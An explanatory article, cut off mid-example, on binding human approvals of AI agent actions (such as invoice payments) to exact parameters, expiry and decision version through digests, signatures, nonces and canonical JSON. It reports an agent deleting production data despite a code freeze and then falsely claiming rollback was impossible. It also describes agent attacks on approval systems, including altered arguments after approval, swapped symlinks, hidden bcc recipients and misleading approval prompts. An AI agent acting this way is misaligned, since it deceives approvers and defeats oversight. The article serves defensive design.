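# Binding an approved AI agent action to its exact parameters, expiry and version

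## Why an approved action can differ from the one that runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a job and carries it out through other software, such as paying a supplier, editing a customer record, or putting a new release on a server. Organisations often want a person to approve such actions first. Binding ties that approval to one exact action, a deadline, and the versions of the rules and records behind the decision. The system then refuses an action that has changed since the approval, a decision that a later one has replaced, or a payment that arrives too late. European payment law has contained a simple form of this since 2018. Binding is harder with agents because a lot of software, and sometimes a lot of time, separates the person who approves an action from the program that carries it out.

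### How a request becomes a tool call

A language model only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular values. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, the call contains the tool's name and its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather` with the location "New York". The model picks a tool, a client program sends the call to a server, and the server runs it and returns a result. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require this or prescribe how to ask the human.

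The call is also several steps removed from what the user typed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, and translates the plan into tool calls, ending with an operation that has a specific amount and recipient. Much can change during these steps, so approving the goal does not amount to approving the operation. Approval needs to cover the action, meaning one fully specified operation with its tool, every argument, the target and the account it runs under.

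The approver may be a person, a policy engine (a program that applies written rules) or another model. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how approval works in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run pauses, and it continues once somebody has approved or rejected the call. For some kinds of tool, code can approve or reject the call without a pause. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. It also notes that some deployed agents already send the approval question to a language model.

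After approval, a gateway should run the action instead of the agent. The gateway is a component outside the agent's reach that holds the bank credentials and checks the approval before acting. An O'Reilly article compares this arrangement to an operating system, where ordinary programs can compute freely but must go through the kernel to change anything that matters. On this view, the agent's output is an untrusted request, like a form submitted by an unknown user. An "approved" flag alone gives the gateway very little to check, so it needs a protected record, called an execution contract, that ties the approval to one exact action, its expiry and the versions behind the decision.

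### What comes between the yes and the payment

Most of the trouble arises because approval and execution can happen at different times and in different programs. People may take a while to respond, so OpenAI lets a developer save the paused run to a file or database, shut down the server, and load the run later, possibly in a different process. OpenAI's *Results and state* recommends the same approach for any review that happens outside the original request. Because the code may change while an approval is pending, OpenAI suggests that developers who expect long waits install two versions of its toolkit side by side and load each saved run with the correct version.

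Each time the software reloads an action, it may rebuild it from something other than what the approver saw. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which the approval covers writing to the file `a.txt`, but the program later rereads stored state that somebody has altered and writes to `b.txt` instead. The approval's identifier, the tool and the format of the call all look the same as before. This can also happen when a program reconstructs the call from a conversation transcript, reattaches the arguments, or looks them up in a database.

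Adding a check does not necessarily help. In the workflow software Lobster, Zhu and colleagues compared two executions that checked the same fields in the same way. One reread the workflow from storage after the check and so ran the altered version. The other ran the copy it had checked, so the alteration had no effect. They tested released code, but only against synthetic targets, and the Lobster attack needs another process that can write to the workflow between pause and resume. The test therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often this happens. The weakness affects more than one product. In four of the eight agent runtimes where Kodathala and colleagues could measure it, something could still change the action after approval.

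Circumstances can change after approval even if the action itself does not. Muro's *After ‘Allow’* describes a procurement agent whose $42,000 supplier payment passes every control. Three minutes later the company puts the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment reaches execution. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one at $4,800, but before the money leaves, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Both examples are constructed, and in both the approval was right when it was given. In Muro's example only five minutes passed, so an expiry deadline of ordinary length would not have stopped the payment.

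A mismatch is more likely when a company splits approval and execution between systems. *DAS Execution Finality* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one system judges a request permissible and another executes it, often without rechecking the evidence against the operation it is about to run. The paper is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, and is not an IETF standard.

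### Three failures on one invoice

In an invented example, an agent asks to pay supplier S-118 18,400.00 euros for invoice 2093. The approver agrees at 10:00, and the approval expires at 10:15. The execution contract records this as decision version 3, because the approver had earlier put the request on hold and then sent it back for a missing delivery note. It also records that policy version 12 was in force and that the supplier's record was at revision 57.

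Parameter mutation is a change to an action's arguments between approval and execution. At 10:04 the paused run resumes and loads arguments from storage with an amount of 81,400.00 euros. The tool, supplier and approval identifier are correct, but S-118 receives more than four times the approved amount.

Decision substitution means running an action under an approval given for another action, or under a decision that a later one has replaced. For example, the agent might attach the approval for invoice 2093 to invoice 2101, which nobody has looked at. Or a payment worker might fetch decision version 3, an approval, at 10:01. At 10:06 the approver learns that the goods arrived broken and issues version 4, a refusal, but the worker still pays at 10:08 under version 3.

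Expired execution is the simplest case, in which the action runs after its approval has lapsed. Suppose the bank's interface goes down at 10:02 and the payment waits in a queue until 10:21, when it is sent. Nobody has changed anything, but the approver agreed to a payment before 10:15 and may have had reasons for that limit.

A gateway can detect a changed amount or invoice number by carefully comparing the action it receives with the approved one. This comparison won't reveal that the decision has been overtaken or the deadline has passed, because the action is still identical to the one approved. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definition. They include the resource, operation, account and policy context in an action's meaning, but exclude expiry and the number of times the action has run, which belong to the history of the approval.

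These names are descriptive, and no standard defines them. Zhu and colleagues use "approval-preserving action substitution" and Kodathala and colleagues use "post-approval substitution". Both terms cover most of parameter mutation and part of decision substitution. Bhadane and colleagues use "stale-decision execution" for any approval that later events have invalidated, which includes the $7,200 estimate, where the approver never issued a new decision. The contract on invoice 2093 includes the policy version and the record revision to cover that case. Anyone comparing these papers has to go by what each one tests rather than the term it uses.

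### Digest, signature and nonce

Three tools from cryptography do most of the work of binding, and none of them is new.

A digest is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function takes the written-out action, however long it is, and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, which Kodathala and colleagues use, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing 18,400.00 to 18,400.01 gives one with no visible relation to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. The gateway can therefore keep the digest of the approved action and compare it with the digest of whatever arrives later. Because the function works on characters rather than meaning, everybody has to write the action down in exactly the same way.

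A digest doesn't show who approved a payment. The agent can compute the digest of any payment, so if the gateway accepted a digest as proof of approval, the agent could approve its own payments. A digital signature prevents this. The approver has a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. The approver's device uses the private key to sign the digest, and anyone with the public key can verify that the matching private key signed that digest. Nobody can make a valid signature without the private key, and a signature over one digest is not valid for another. In Agent Step-Up (ASU), the open research gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the private key is a passkey on the user's phone, the same kind of credential that people use to log in to websites without a password.

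The remaining problem is that an approved action can run more than once. Suppose the signed approval for invoice 2093 reaches the gateway twice, at 10:03 and 10:05. Both copies are genuine and match the action. A nonce prevents the second payment. It is a value the system uses only once, typically a long random number, and it goes into the approval before the approver signs. The gateway marks the nonce as used when the first payment starts and refuses the second. The nonce also distinguishes two approvals of the same action, in case the company wants to make the same payment again next month.

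UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* show that a basic version takes little code. The approval is a record with five entries: the digest of the action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later, and a random 16-byte nonce. Before acting, the program checks that the approval has not expired, that the digest of the current action matches the recorded one, and that nobody has used the nonce before.

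In the invoice 2093 example, those checks reject the payment of 81,400.00 euros and the payment of invoice 2101 because their digests don't match the approved one. They reject the payment at 10:21 because the approval has expired. But the payment at 10:08, after the approver had changed their mind, still passes because the digest matches, the approval hasn't expired and the nonce hasn't been used. To stop it, the gateway must also check whether version 3 is still the current decision.

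### The European payment rule of 2018

Banks faced a version of this problem long before agents did. If the one-time code a customer types to confirm a transfer proves only that the customer is present, a fraudster who obtains the code can use it to confirm a different transfer. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), headed "Dynamic linking", addresses this. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code the provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and the payee the payer agreed to, and any change to either invalidates it.

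Article 4 covers some of the rest by requiring that a provider accept each code only once, that nobody can forge a code, and that nobody can generate a new code from knowledge of earlier ones. These requirements do roughly what a nonce and a signature do, although the regulation names neither. It specifies results and leaves the technique open. The European Banking Authority confirmed this in answer to a question, saying that the code need not even be calculated on the payer's device. But Article 5 does require the provider to protect the displayed information through every phase, from the generation of the code to its use, because otherwise the payer could read one amount and confirm another.

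Kodathala and colleagues take this rule as their template for agents. On invoice 2093, changing the supplier or adding a cent would void the approval. But the rule protects only the payee and the amount, so the code would still match if the agent moved the approval to invoice 2101, from the same supplier for the same sum. Articles 4 and 5 also set no time limit for using the payer's code for a transfer, and they don't provide for a later decision that replaces an earlier one. The rule's scope is reasonable for a bank transfer, which consists almost entirely of an amount and a payee. An email has a body, attachments and perhaps a blind copy, and a deployment has an artefact, a target and a configuration. Fixing only two of those fields would leave the agent plenty of room to change the action, so for agents the binding has to cover every argument.

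### Which actions justify the cost, and whom the design trusts

Reading a file does not need all of these controls. Slides from UT Austin sort effects into five tiers by consequence and reversibility. Reading a repository and editing a local working copy run automatically, while a draft that others can see but that is easy to withdraw calls for a notification. Exact human approval begins with effects that reach outsiders or where a mistake would have serious consequences: sending an email, publishing a grade, deploying software. Deleting data or replacing a master key requires two people or an emergency procedure. Bhadane and colleagues use a shorter scale (reversible, compensable, irreversible) to set how much doubt the system may tolerate before it stops. Similarly, the European Commission lets providers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, subject to a cap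 on either the running total (100 euros) or the number of consecutive payments (five).

Exact approval takes little computing time. In ASU's own tests on a laptop, a call that needs approval returned in a median of 3.5 milliseconds, excluding network delay and the time a human takes to decide. O'Reilly compares a 200-millisecond check with a duplicated $50,000 order, but concedes that the overhead is not worth it for simple summarising. The greater burden is on the reviewer's attention, which is a good reason to keep exact approval for actions that are irreversible, costly or visible to outsiders.

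Telling an agent not to make changes may not stop it. UT Austin describes a July 2025 incident involving the company SaaStr on the coding platform Replit. The user had ordered a code freeze several times, but the agent ran a destructive database change that deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then falsely reported that no rollback was possible, but a restore worked. The freeze existed only as words in the conversation, the agent's credentials gave it access to the production database, and no human saw the exact change before it ran.

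Binding therefore assumes that the agent may be mistaken or manipulated and that the gateway is neither. Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the model, everything it reads, its tools, the software that runs it and the computer it runs on, and will change arguments after approval or replay anything the attacker has seen. They trust the user's phone and the gateway, including its rules, credentials and records. Zhu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who controls a single input after the review, but they too trust the store of approvals, the secret key and the component that executes the action.

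The cryptography doesn't make that assumption true. A gateway with a bug in its comparison can pay the wrong invoice even when the signature is valid. Wu and colleagues list what their scheme cannot establish, including whether the evidence behind a decision is true and whether every route to the effect passes through the check. The second is easy to get wrong in practice. If the bank password is also in a configuration file that the agent can read, the agent can pay invoice 2093 without going through the gateway or any of its checks.

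## Describing the action exactly: fields, canonical form and digest

A digest protects only the fields that went into it, so before anyone approves anything, a program outside the agent has to write the action down completely, in a way that produces the same bytes every time. The work has six steps:

1. List every field of the action that can change the outcome.
2. Fill in the defaults, so that no tool supplies a missing value later.
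3. Resolve references. Replace any name that could come to mean something else, such as a link or "latest", with the thing it means now.
4. Reject the request if it contains a field that the tool's definition does not list, or a value of the wrong type.
5. Write the result in canonical form, the single agreed way of writing an action as bytes.
6. Compute the digest of those bytes.

Wu and colleagues' scheme also requires the action to be "fully materialized" before anyone decides on it, so that no later program has to fill in missing details.

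The more serious mistake in these steps is to treat two different payments as the same, because the gateway then runs one that nobody approved. Treating two spellings of one payment as different makes the gateway refuse a legitimate request, which somebody then has to approve again. A designer who is unsure whether a difference matters should therefore keep it.

### Which fields to include

ASU's gateway builds a record that Kodathala and colleagues call an effect descriptor. It contains the tool, one of eight effect classes (read, write, delete, send, pay, exec, net or admin), the arguments with their types, and a combined list of all the targets. It also includes the user, the session, the agent, where the agent claims the request came from, and the issue and expiry times. The record leaves out the agent's explanation of the request, because the explanation doesn't affect what runs and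 different wordings would give the same request different digests. Retry counters and tracing numbers should be left out for the same reasons.

Whether to include times in the descriptor is debatable. If it contains the issue time, the same payment requested a minute later has a different digest. In the invoice 2093 example, the execution contract stores the expiry and nonce alongside the digest, so the digest covers only the payment.

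Some hashes with "action" in their name don't cover the action's arguments. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF, defines an `action_ref` as the SHA-256 of the agent's identifier, the action type, the required scope and a timestamp. Payments of 18,400 and 81,400 euros would have the same `action_ref` if those four fields matched. That is enough for the draft's purpose of matching records that different systems keep about one event. But the draft describes the value as a hash of "the canonical representation of the action", and a developer who took that literally and used it for approvals would leave the amount unprotected.

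The opposite mistake is to hash the arguments alone. Calls to `view_supplier` and `delete_supplier` that both have the single argument S-118 have the same argument hash. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), an individual draft on matching approvals to later events, forbids calling a hash of the parameters an action digest. Its own digest covers ten named values, including the action's name, the customer whose system it belongs to, the hash of the parameters and a nonce. Because of the nonce, every attempt at the same action has a different digest. This suits an audit trail, where each attempt needs its own label, but a gateway that checks whether two requests are the same action needs a digest without the nonce.

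### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Tool calls are usually sent as JSON, a text format that represents data as names and values inside braces. The same data can be written in JSON in many ways, because the names can come in any order, spaces are optional, and 4.5 and 4.50 are the same number. SHA-256 produces a different digest for each way of writing it.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785, June 2020) defines a single way to write any given piece of JSON data. It has informational status, so it is not an internet standard, and it has had two verified corrections since publication. ASU and Toraman's draft both use it.

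JCS removes all whitespace between elements and sorts the names within each object, including nested objects. It sorts by the numerical value of UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit pieces in which JavaScript, Java and .NET store text. This gives the same order as most other sorting methods for names in plain English letters, but not for unusual characters. For example, the RFC's test data puts a grinning-face emoji before a certain Hebrew letter, while sorting by Unicode code point would put it after. Hopley (2026), in *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts*, wrongly says that JCS sorts by code point, and a programmer who followed that description would get different digests for such names. The simplest protection is to use only plain English letters in field names.

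JCS preserves the order of lists. Order matters for the arguments of a command but not for a list of email recipients. JCS cannot distinguish the two, so each tool's definition has to specify which lists are ordered. Acta sorts its list of scopes before applying JCS.

The canonical form writes numbers as JavaScript prints them. In the RFC's example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, 2e-3 becomes 0.002 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. JavaScript keeps only about 16 significant digits, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. For the same reason, whole numbers are safe only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. A JavaScript program that reads the account number 9007199254740993 as a number silently gets 9007199254740992, which may belong to someone else. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to use strings (text in quotation marks) for numbers that don't fit within these limits. They give money as another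 case where ordinary JSON numbers are a poor choice.

In strings, JCS standardises only the escapes, the codes that JSON uses for certain characters. Quotation marks and backslashes get a backslash before them. Line breaks, tabs and three other control characters have short escapes such as `\n`, and the remaining control characters use a code in lower-case hexadecimal, such as `\u000f`. Everything else appears as itself, so `\u0042` becomes the letter B. Finally, the whole text is encoded as UTF-8. A conforming program must stop with an error if the input contains a broken Unicode character or a numeric value that isn't a real number, such as infinity.

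JCS leaves the characters of a string as they are. Unicode has two ways of writing é, as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and they look the same on screen. Unicode normalisation would turn one into the other, but JCS doesn't apply it, so the two have different digests. JCS also treats dates as ordinary strings. The RFC gives the example of a program that reads "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" as a date and writes it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z". Both strings represent the same moment, but their digests are different.

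Hopley's main argument is that two programs can both follow JCS correctly and still produce different digests. A tool's designers must therefore decide how to write dates, names and units before JCS is useful. Hopley requires timestamps as whole milliseconds since 1970, because noon in London in winter can be written as text in at least three valid ways. Where a service accepts both `tx_id` and `transaction_id`, one must be the official name, and the software must translate the other before hashing. Apart from such listed aliases, Hopley wants programs to reject a value in the wrong format instead of converting it, since each program may convert it differently and nobody may notice until an audit months later. Hopley also adds a field for the version of the rules, so that anyone checking an old record knows how to recompute its digest.

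### Invoice 2093 in canonical form

The agent asks to pay invoice 2093. After the gateway has filled in defaults and resolved references, the action might look like this (all the values are invented):

```json
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "run_as": "accounts-payable",
  "args": {
    "supplier": "S-118",
    "payee_account": "ACCT-7731",
    "invoice": "2093",
    "amount_cents": "1840000",
    "currency": "EUR",
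    "debit_account": "OPERATING-EUR",
    "speed": "standard"
  }
}
```

At 10:05 the paused run resumes, and another program writes the same action in its own order:

```json
{"args": {"currency": "EUR", "amount_cents": "1840000",
 "speed": "standard", "invoice": "2093", "supplier": "S-118",
 "debit_account": "OPERATING-EUR", "payee_account": "ACCT-7731"},
 "tool": "pay_invoice", "run_as": "accounts-payable"}
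```

JCS turns both texts into the same single line, broken here only to fit the page:

```
{"args":{"amount_cents":"1840000","currency":"EUR",
"debit_account":"OPERATING-EUR","invoice":"2093",
"payee_account":"ACCT-7731","speed":"standard",
"supplier":"S-118"},"run_as":"accounts-payable",
"tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The digest is

h = SHA-256(JCS(action))

and because the canonical form is the same, both texts have the same digest, h1. Now suppose that something changes one digit of the amount, from 1840000 to 1940000, which adds 1,000 euros. The canonical form differs in one character and its digest is h2. The gateway holds an approval for h1, so it refuses the payment. It doesn't need to work out which field changed, although a good error message would.

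The action includes `payee_account` because the agent's request named only "S-118", a reference to a supplier record. If the action contained only that reference, someone could edit the record's bank details after the approval, and the payment would go to the new account under an unchanged digest. With the account number in the action, the edit changes the digest and the payment is refused.

The amount is a string here, as Hopley recommends. A whole number this size would also work, but JCS treats `"1840000"` and `1840000` as different values, so everybody has to use the same type.

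A digest can also reveal the values that were hashed. Suppose h1 appears in a public log, and a competitor knows or can guess everything about the payment except the amount. An ordinary laptop can quickly hash all ten million possible amounts up to 100,000 euros and find the one that gives h1. Toraman guards against this by requiring the hashed values to include a nonce with at least 128 bits of randomness. A company that leaves the nonce out of the action digest, as in this example, should keep the digest as confidential as the payment.

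A system can work without canonical form. JSON Web Signature, an older standard that Rundgren and colleagues discuss, encodes the original bytes in a fixed alphabet and signs those, so nobody has to reproduce them from a second copy. A gateway could likewise store the exact bytes that the approver agreed to and run only those. ASU runs the stored version of an action, but it still needs canonical form because it compares digests when the agent sends the arguments again after approval. An auditor may also want to recompute the digest from a separate record.

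### Resolving what a name refers to

An unchanged text can refer to a changed thing. The gateway should therefore replace names with what they stand for before it computes the digest:

| Argument | In the agent's request | In the action that the gateway hashes |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `../reports/q3.pdf` | `/work/reports/q3.pdf`, after following any links |
| File contents | "the file at that path" | the SHA-256 digest of the file's bytes |
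| Web address | `https://Files.Example/upload` | scheme `https`, host `files.example`, port 443, path `/upload` |
| Email address | `Anna@Example.COM` | `anna@example.com` |
| Shell command | `rm -r "old reports"` | the list `rm`, `-r`, `old reports` |
| Amount | 18,400.00 euros | `1840000` and `EUR` |
| Software release | `shop:latest` | the digest of one particular build |

ASU converts each file path to an absolute path, starting from the agent's working folder, and resolves symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. If the agent gets approval to overwrite `notes.txt` and then makes `notes.txt` point to the password file, the path stays the same even though it now leads to a different file. Kodathala and colleagues tried such a swap in scripted trials with a simulated approver. It succeeded every time when the approval was not tied to the action, and never against the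 designs that bound the approval to the action. ASU can follow links only when the program that executes the action runs on the same machine as the gateway, because otherwise the links are in a file system that the gateway cannot access.

A resolved path does not identify the file's contents. An agent could get approval to email `q3.pdf` to the auditors, then replace the file before sending it. Hashing the contents separately and including that digest in the action ties the approval to those contents, and keeps the action short even if the attachment is large. A draft submitted to the IETF on binding payloads treats citing outside content by its digest as one of four basic steps. According to the draft, every specification has restated these steps with small variations, so systems built to different specifications cannot work together.

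ASU reduces web addresses to their scheme, host, port and path. It rejects addresses that contain user information, the optional part before an @ sign, because an address like `https://bank.example@evil.example/` looks like a link to the bank but leads to evil.example. The rule as described also drops the query string, the part after a question mark, where many web services take their parameters. This should be safe in ASU, which runs the stored descriptor, so the request would lack the query too. But if a system copied the rule and then ran the agent's original address, an approval for `/transfer?to=S-118` would also cover `/transfer?to=S-999`, because the two would share a digest. Systems should therefore run the version that went into the digest.

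Email addresses are put in lower case, and ASU converts international domain names to their standard ASCII encoding. A domain with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one then has an obviously different spelling from the domain it resembles. Mail servers are allowed to treat `Anna` and `anna` as two mailboxes, but hardly any do, so merging them is a reasonable exception to the advice about keeping differences.

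Shell commands are harder, because a shell interprets a line of text before it runs anything. If the quotation marks are left out of `rm -r "old reports"`, the command deletes two folders called "old" and "reports" instead of the one called "old reports". ASU requires a list of separate arguments, so there is no line of text to interpret. An agent can get around this by running `bash -c` with a whole script as one argument. The digest still fixes the script's text, but not what the script will do, so ASU puts a warning on the approval card.

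The safest way to record an amount of money is as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, with a single currency code. The number is ambiguous without the code, because the yen has no smaller unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into a thousand smaller units.

A reference to the newest version of something looks definite, so it is easy to overlook that its target can change. At 10:00 `shop:latest` may mean build 881, which the approver has tested. If a colleague publishes build 882 at 10:10, the deployment puts that build on the server instead, and the action's digest stays the same because the action still contains `shop:latest`. A branch name in a code repository and a request to pay "all open invoices" have the same problem. The action has to name the specific build, commit or invoices.

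A default applied after approval can change the action in much the same way. Suppose the agent omits the payment speed, and the bank's interface uses "standard" when the field is missing. If the bank changes its default to "instant" while the approval is pending, the company makes an instant payment, which it probably can't recall. Filling in `"speed":"standard"` before hashing prevents this only if the gateway also sends that field to the bank.

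### Why unknown fields should stop the action

In ASU each tool has a closed schema, a list of all the arguments it accepts and their types. If a request contains any other argument, the gateway denies it.

Hashing an extra argument with the rest prevents anyone from changing it afterwards, but doesn't help if the checks before the approval misread or skip it. Suppose emails to outsiders need approval, and the program that enforces this rule checks only the `to` field. If the agent adds a `bcc` field with an outside address, the mail server sends a copy to that address too, and the digest covers a recipient that the program never checked. With a closed schema, either the definition lists `bcc` as a recipient and the rule applies to it, or the request fails. ASU always asks for approval when a tool has no schema, and marks this on the card.

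Kodathala and colleagues describe a similar trick with amounts. An agent sends `amount=10000` and `total=-10000` to a system that adds up every field resembling an amount, so the sum is zero and the call appears to move no money. ASU permits one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together. Google's Agent Payments Protocol withstood the attack in the same tests because it has a single amount field, which must be a whole number.

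A closed schema does not catch duplicate fields. If a request contains `"amount_cents":"1840000"` and later `"amount_cents":"8140000"`, many JSON parsers keep the last value without a warning, while some keep the first. The checking program and the paying program might then read different amounts. JCS forbids duplicate names, but an ordinary parser will already have dropped one of them before the JCS step, so the gateway has to check for duplicates while it parses the original text.

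### Ambiguous joins, decimal numbers and too much tidying

Homemade digest code often joins the values and hashes the result. For invoice "2093" and amount "1840000" (in cents), the joined text is 20931840000. Invoice "209" and amount "31840000" give the same text, so an approval to pay 18,400 euros on one invoice would also permit 318,400 euros on another. A separator helps only if it can never occur inside a value. JSON avoids the problem because every value is named and enclosed in quotation marks. Toraman's draft comes with a test that swaps the values of two fields and checks that the result fails.

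Programs in different languages can compute different digests for the same decimal number because they write it differently. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which applies rules and approvals before tool calls run, has versions for several languages, including Python and TypeScript. According to Kodathala and colleagues, its approval design cites RFC 8785, but the software writes decimal numbers the way Python does. For example, Python writes a millionth as `1e-06`, while RFC 8785 uses `0.000001`. The project's own documentation says that three of five sample numbers would have a different digest in a checking program written in another language.

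In this failure, the same number is written in two ways, so the digests don't match and the gateway refuses a valid action. This is inconvenient but safe, because two different numbers are never written the same way and so nothing unapproved runs. The rounded account number from earlier is dangerous because rounding turns two different values into one. Keeping decimal numbers out of actions and writing long numbers as strings avoids both problems.

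Hopley ran 24 test objects through eight JCS libraries in eight languages in May 2026 and reports identical bytes in all 192 cases. This is encouraging, but it is Hopley's own test on a small set of examples. Hopley also calls the libraries' authors non-overlapping, although Samuel Erdtman, a co-author of the RFC, is listed for both the TypeScript and the Java library. Such tests matter for projects like AegisAgent, whose Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust programs must compute the same digest for the same action. AegisAgent wrote its own scheme to do this, described in *aegis-jcs-1 canonicalization scheme for action_hash* (2026). Any team with the same need should run a shared set of test actions through every version of its software before relying on the digests.

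A canonical form can also remove differences that matter. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes one in which actions with the same meaning have the same digest, whichever agent software they come from. In one worked example, three versions of an email get the same digest. The second has its fields in a different order, which is harmless. The third adds a space at the end of the body and a field containing only `null`, JSON's word for "no value". An extra space doesn't matter in an email, but it might in a password or a configuration file. Dropping `null` is riskier, because many web services treat it as an instruction to clear a field. Under such a rule, an approval to change a supplier's address could also cover a request that changes the address and deletes the tax number.

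Fatmi reports that 10,000 inputs in a test on one workstation all produced the same digest. This shows that the software recognises equivalent requests, but not that it distinguishes different ones, because a program that gave every action the same digest would also pass. A useful test also needs pairs of actions that differ in one important detail.

### Binding the tool call or the intended effect

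Everything described so far fixes what the agent asks a tool to do, but approvers mostly care about the result. A workshop paper by Qi Zhang, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, states the alternative in its title, *Approve the effect, not the tool call*. There is a good case for this. An email to `finance-all` goes to whoever is on that mailing list, so the same call may reach 12 people in the morning and 13 in the afternoon. Conversely, two tools may be able to make the same payment, and the approver wouldn't care which one the company used. But if the approval is tied to one tool and that tool is out of service, the company can't use the approval for the other.

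The gateway can compare two calls exactly, but it has to decide before the effect exists, so it can only predict the effect. That prediction depends on services it doesn't control. A description of an effect may also be too loose. For example, "S-118 receives 18,400 euros" doesn't specify which of the company's accounts pays or whether the payment settles invoice 2093 or 2101. ASU is closer to the tool call than the name "effect descriptor" suggests. Its digest covers the call with its arguments resolved, plus a class such as "pay" and a list of targets.

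Wu and colleagues combine the two ideas. They start from a trusted statement of what the user wants, which fixes some details and lets others vary within limits. The final action must stay within those limits, but the decision still covers only that one action, with its specific amount and recipient. They say this can't guarantee that the statement captures what the person had in mind.

For most systems, it is better to bind the resolved call and add any consequences the gateway can list beforehand. The email to `finance-all` becomes an email to 12 named addresses, and a command to delete all temporary files becomes a list of files. An approver can check these lists, and if a thirteenth person joins the mailing list after approval, the gateway either emails the original 12 or refuses. Some consequences remain outside the digest, such as an automatic message from the bank to the supplier,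 and the gateway can look for those only when the action runs.

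## Showing the approver the same action that will run

Suppose the agent asks the gateway to pay 18,400 euros to supplier S-181, a fraudster's firm, but tells the approver that it is paying S-118 for invoice 2093. The approver agrees, and their phone signs the digest. The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the digest matches the stored action, and pays the fraudster. The digest and signature worked as intended, because the gateway ran exactly the action that the phone signed, but the approver had seen only the agent's description of the payment.

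Kodathala and colleagues found the same gap when they analysed ASU with Tamarin, a program that either proves properties of a security protocol or finds attacks on it. One of their assumptions is that the human decides from the trusted part of the display. Under that assumption, Tamarin proved that the gateway runs only actions the human approved. When they removed it, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting 500 for an attacker. The proof that the signature covers the executed action held even without the assumption.

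An approver should see the same action that will run, a property that designers of signing systems call "what you see is what you sign". *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) gives the example of hardware wallets, which show a transaction on their own trusted display so that an infected computer can't misrepresent it. When a person approves an agent's action, the agent is the untrusted party, and in many products it also writes the question the approver sees.

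### Building the display from the stored action

The gateway should generate the display from the canonical form it has stored, and the agent should be unable to alter the code that generates the display or the screen that shows it. ASU's gateway sends the display straight to the user's phone, and the agent receives only an identifier for the waiting request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that works this way. It shows the approver a normalised list of the changes an action may make and includes the same list in the signed approval.

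A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so a compromised gateway page could still show one action and obtain a signature for another.

Agents that work through a web browser need an extra step, because they click buttons instead of sending named arguments. Irshad and colleagues built a test page with a "Save draft" button that actually transfers 5,000 to a criminal's account. If the approval prompt copies the button's label, the user is asked to approve saving a draft. Their software reads the form behind the button, finds the recipient and the amount, and shows them in a part of the browser that the web page can't change.

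The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question. Kodathala and colleagues tested it in the protocol's Python toolkit and found that it passes the server's text to the client unchanged. In one test, the text imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account. In another, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both payments ran after the user accepted. The specification already directs developers to a separate mode for sensitive requests, so the result is mainly a warning against using the ordinary form to approve payments.

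### What ASU puts on the screen

ASU puts text values in quotation marks and prints each argument's type beside it. Otherwise the word "true" and the logical value true would look alike, although a tool may treat them differently. Two different actions should never produce the same display, and one of ASU's automated tests checks this. A team that writes a similar test should leave any printed digest out of the comparison, because the digests would differ even if the rest of the two displays were identical.

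Attackers can use blank characters to push the harmful part of a command off the screen, and characters that reverse the direction of text to make a value read differently. ASU replaces every character outside an approved list with a visible code and adds a warning. It replaces a run of blank characters with a marker that shows how many there are. It also truncates long values, adding a warning and a button that shows the rest.

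The title names every target, which in ASU means every recipient, account, web address and file path. Kodathala and colleagues show why with the example of an agent that has to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email accurately except for that copy. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all of them refused it when they saw ASU's display, with both addresses in the title. ASU also checks each target separately and warns if the user has never sent anything there before.

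If a tool has no closed schema, an agent can invent argument names, such as "Target" or "Verified by client". ASU prints argument names only in a separate section and puts `arg.` in front of each, so the approver can't mistake an invented name for one of the gateway's own labels.

The agent's explanation comes last, in a closed box labeled as untrusted. Irshad and colleagues also require the refuse button to be the most prominent and selected by default.

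### The display for invoice 2093

Following these rules, the approver might see this at 10:00 (the values are again invented):

```
PAY 18,400.00 EUR
to "ACCT-7731" from "OPERATING-EUR"

Reason for asking: amount is above 5,000.00 EUR

ACTION
Tool:     pay_invoice
Class:    pay
Runs as:  "accounts-payable"

ARGUMENTS (exact values the gateway will use)
arg.amount_cents:   "1840000"        [amount]
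arg.currency:       "EUR"            [currency]
arg.debit_account:  "OPERATING-EUR"  [account]
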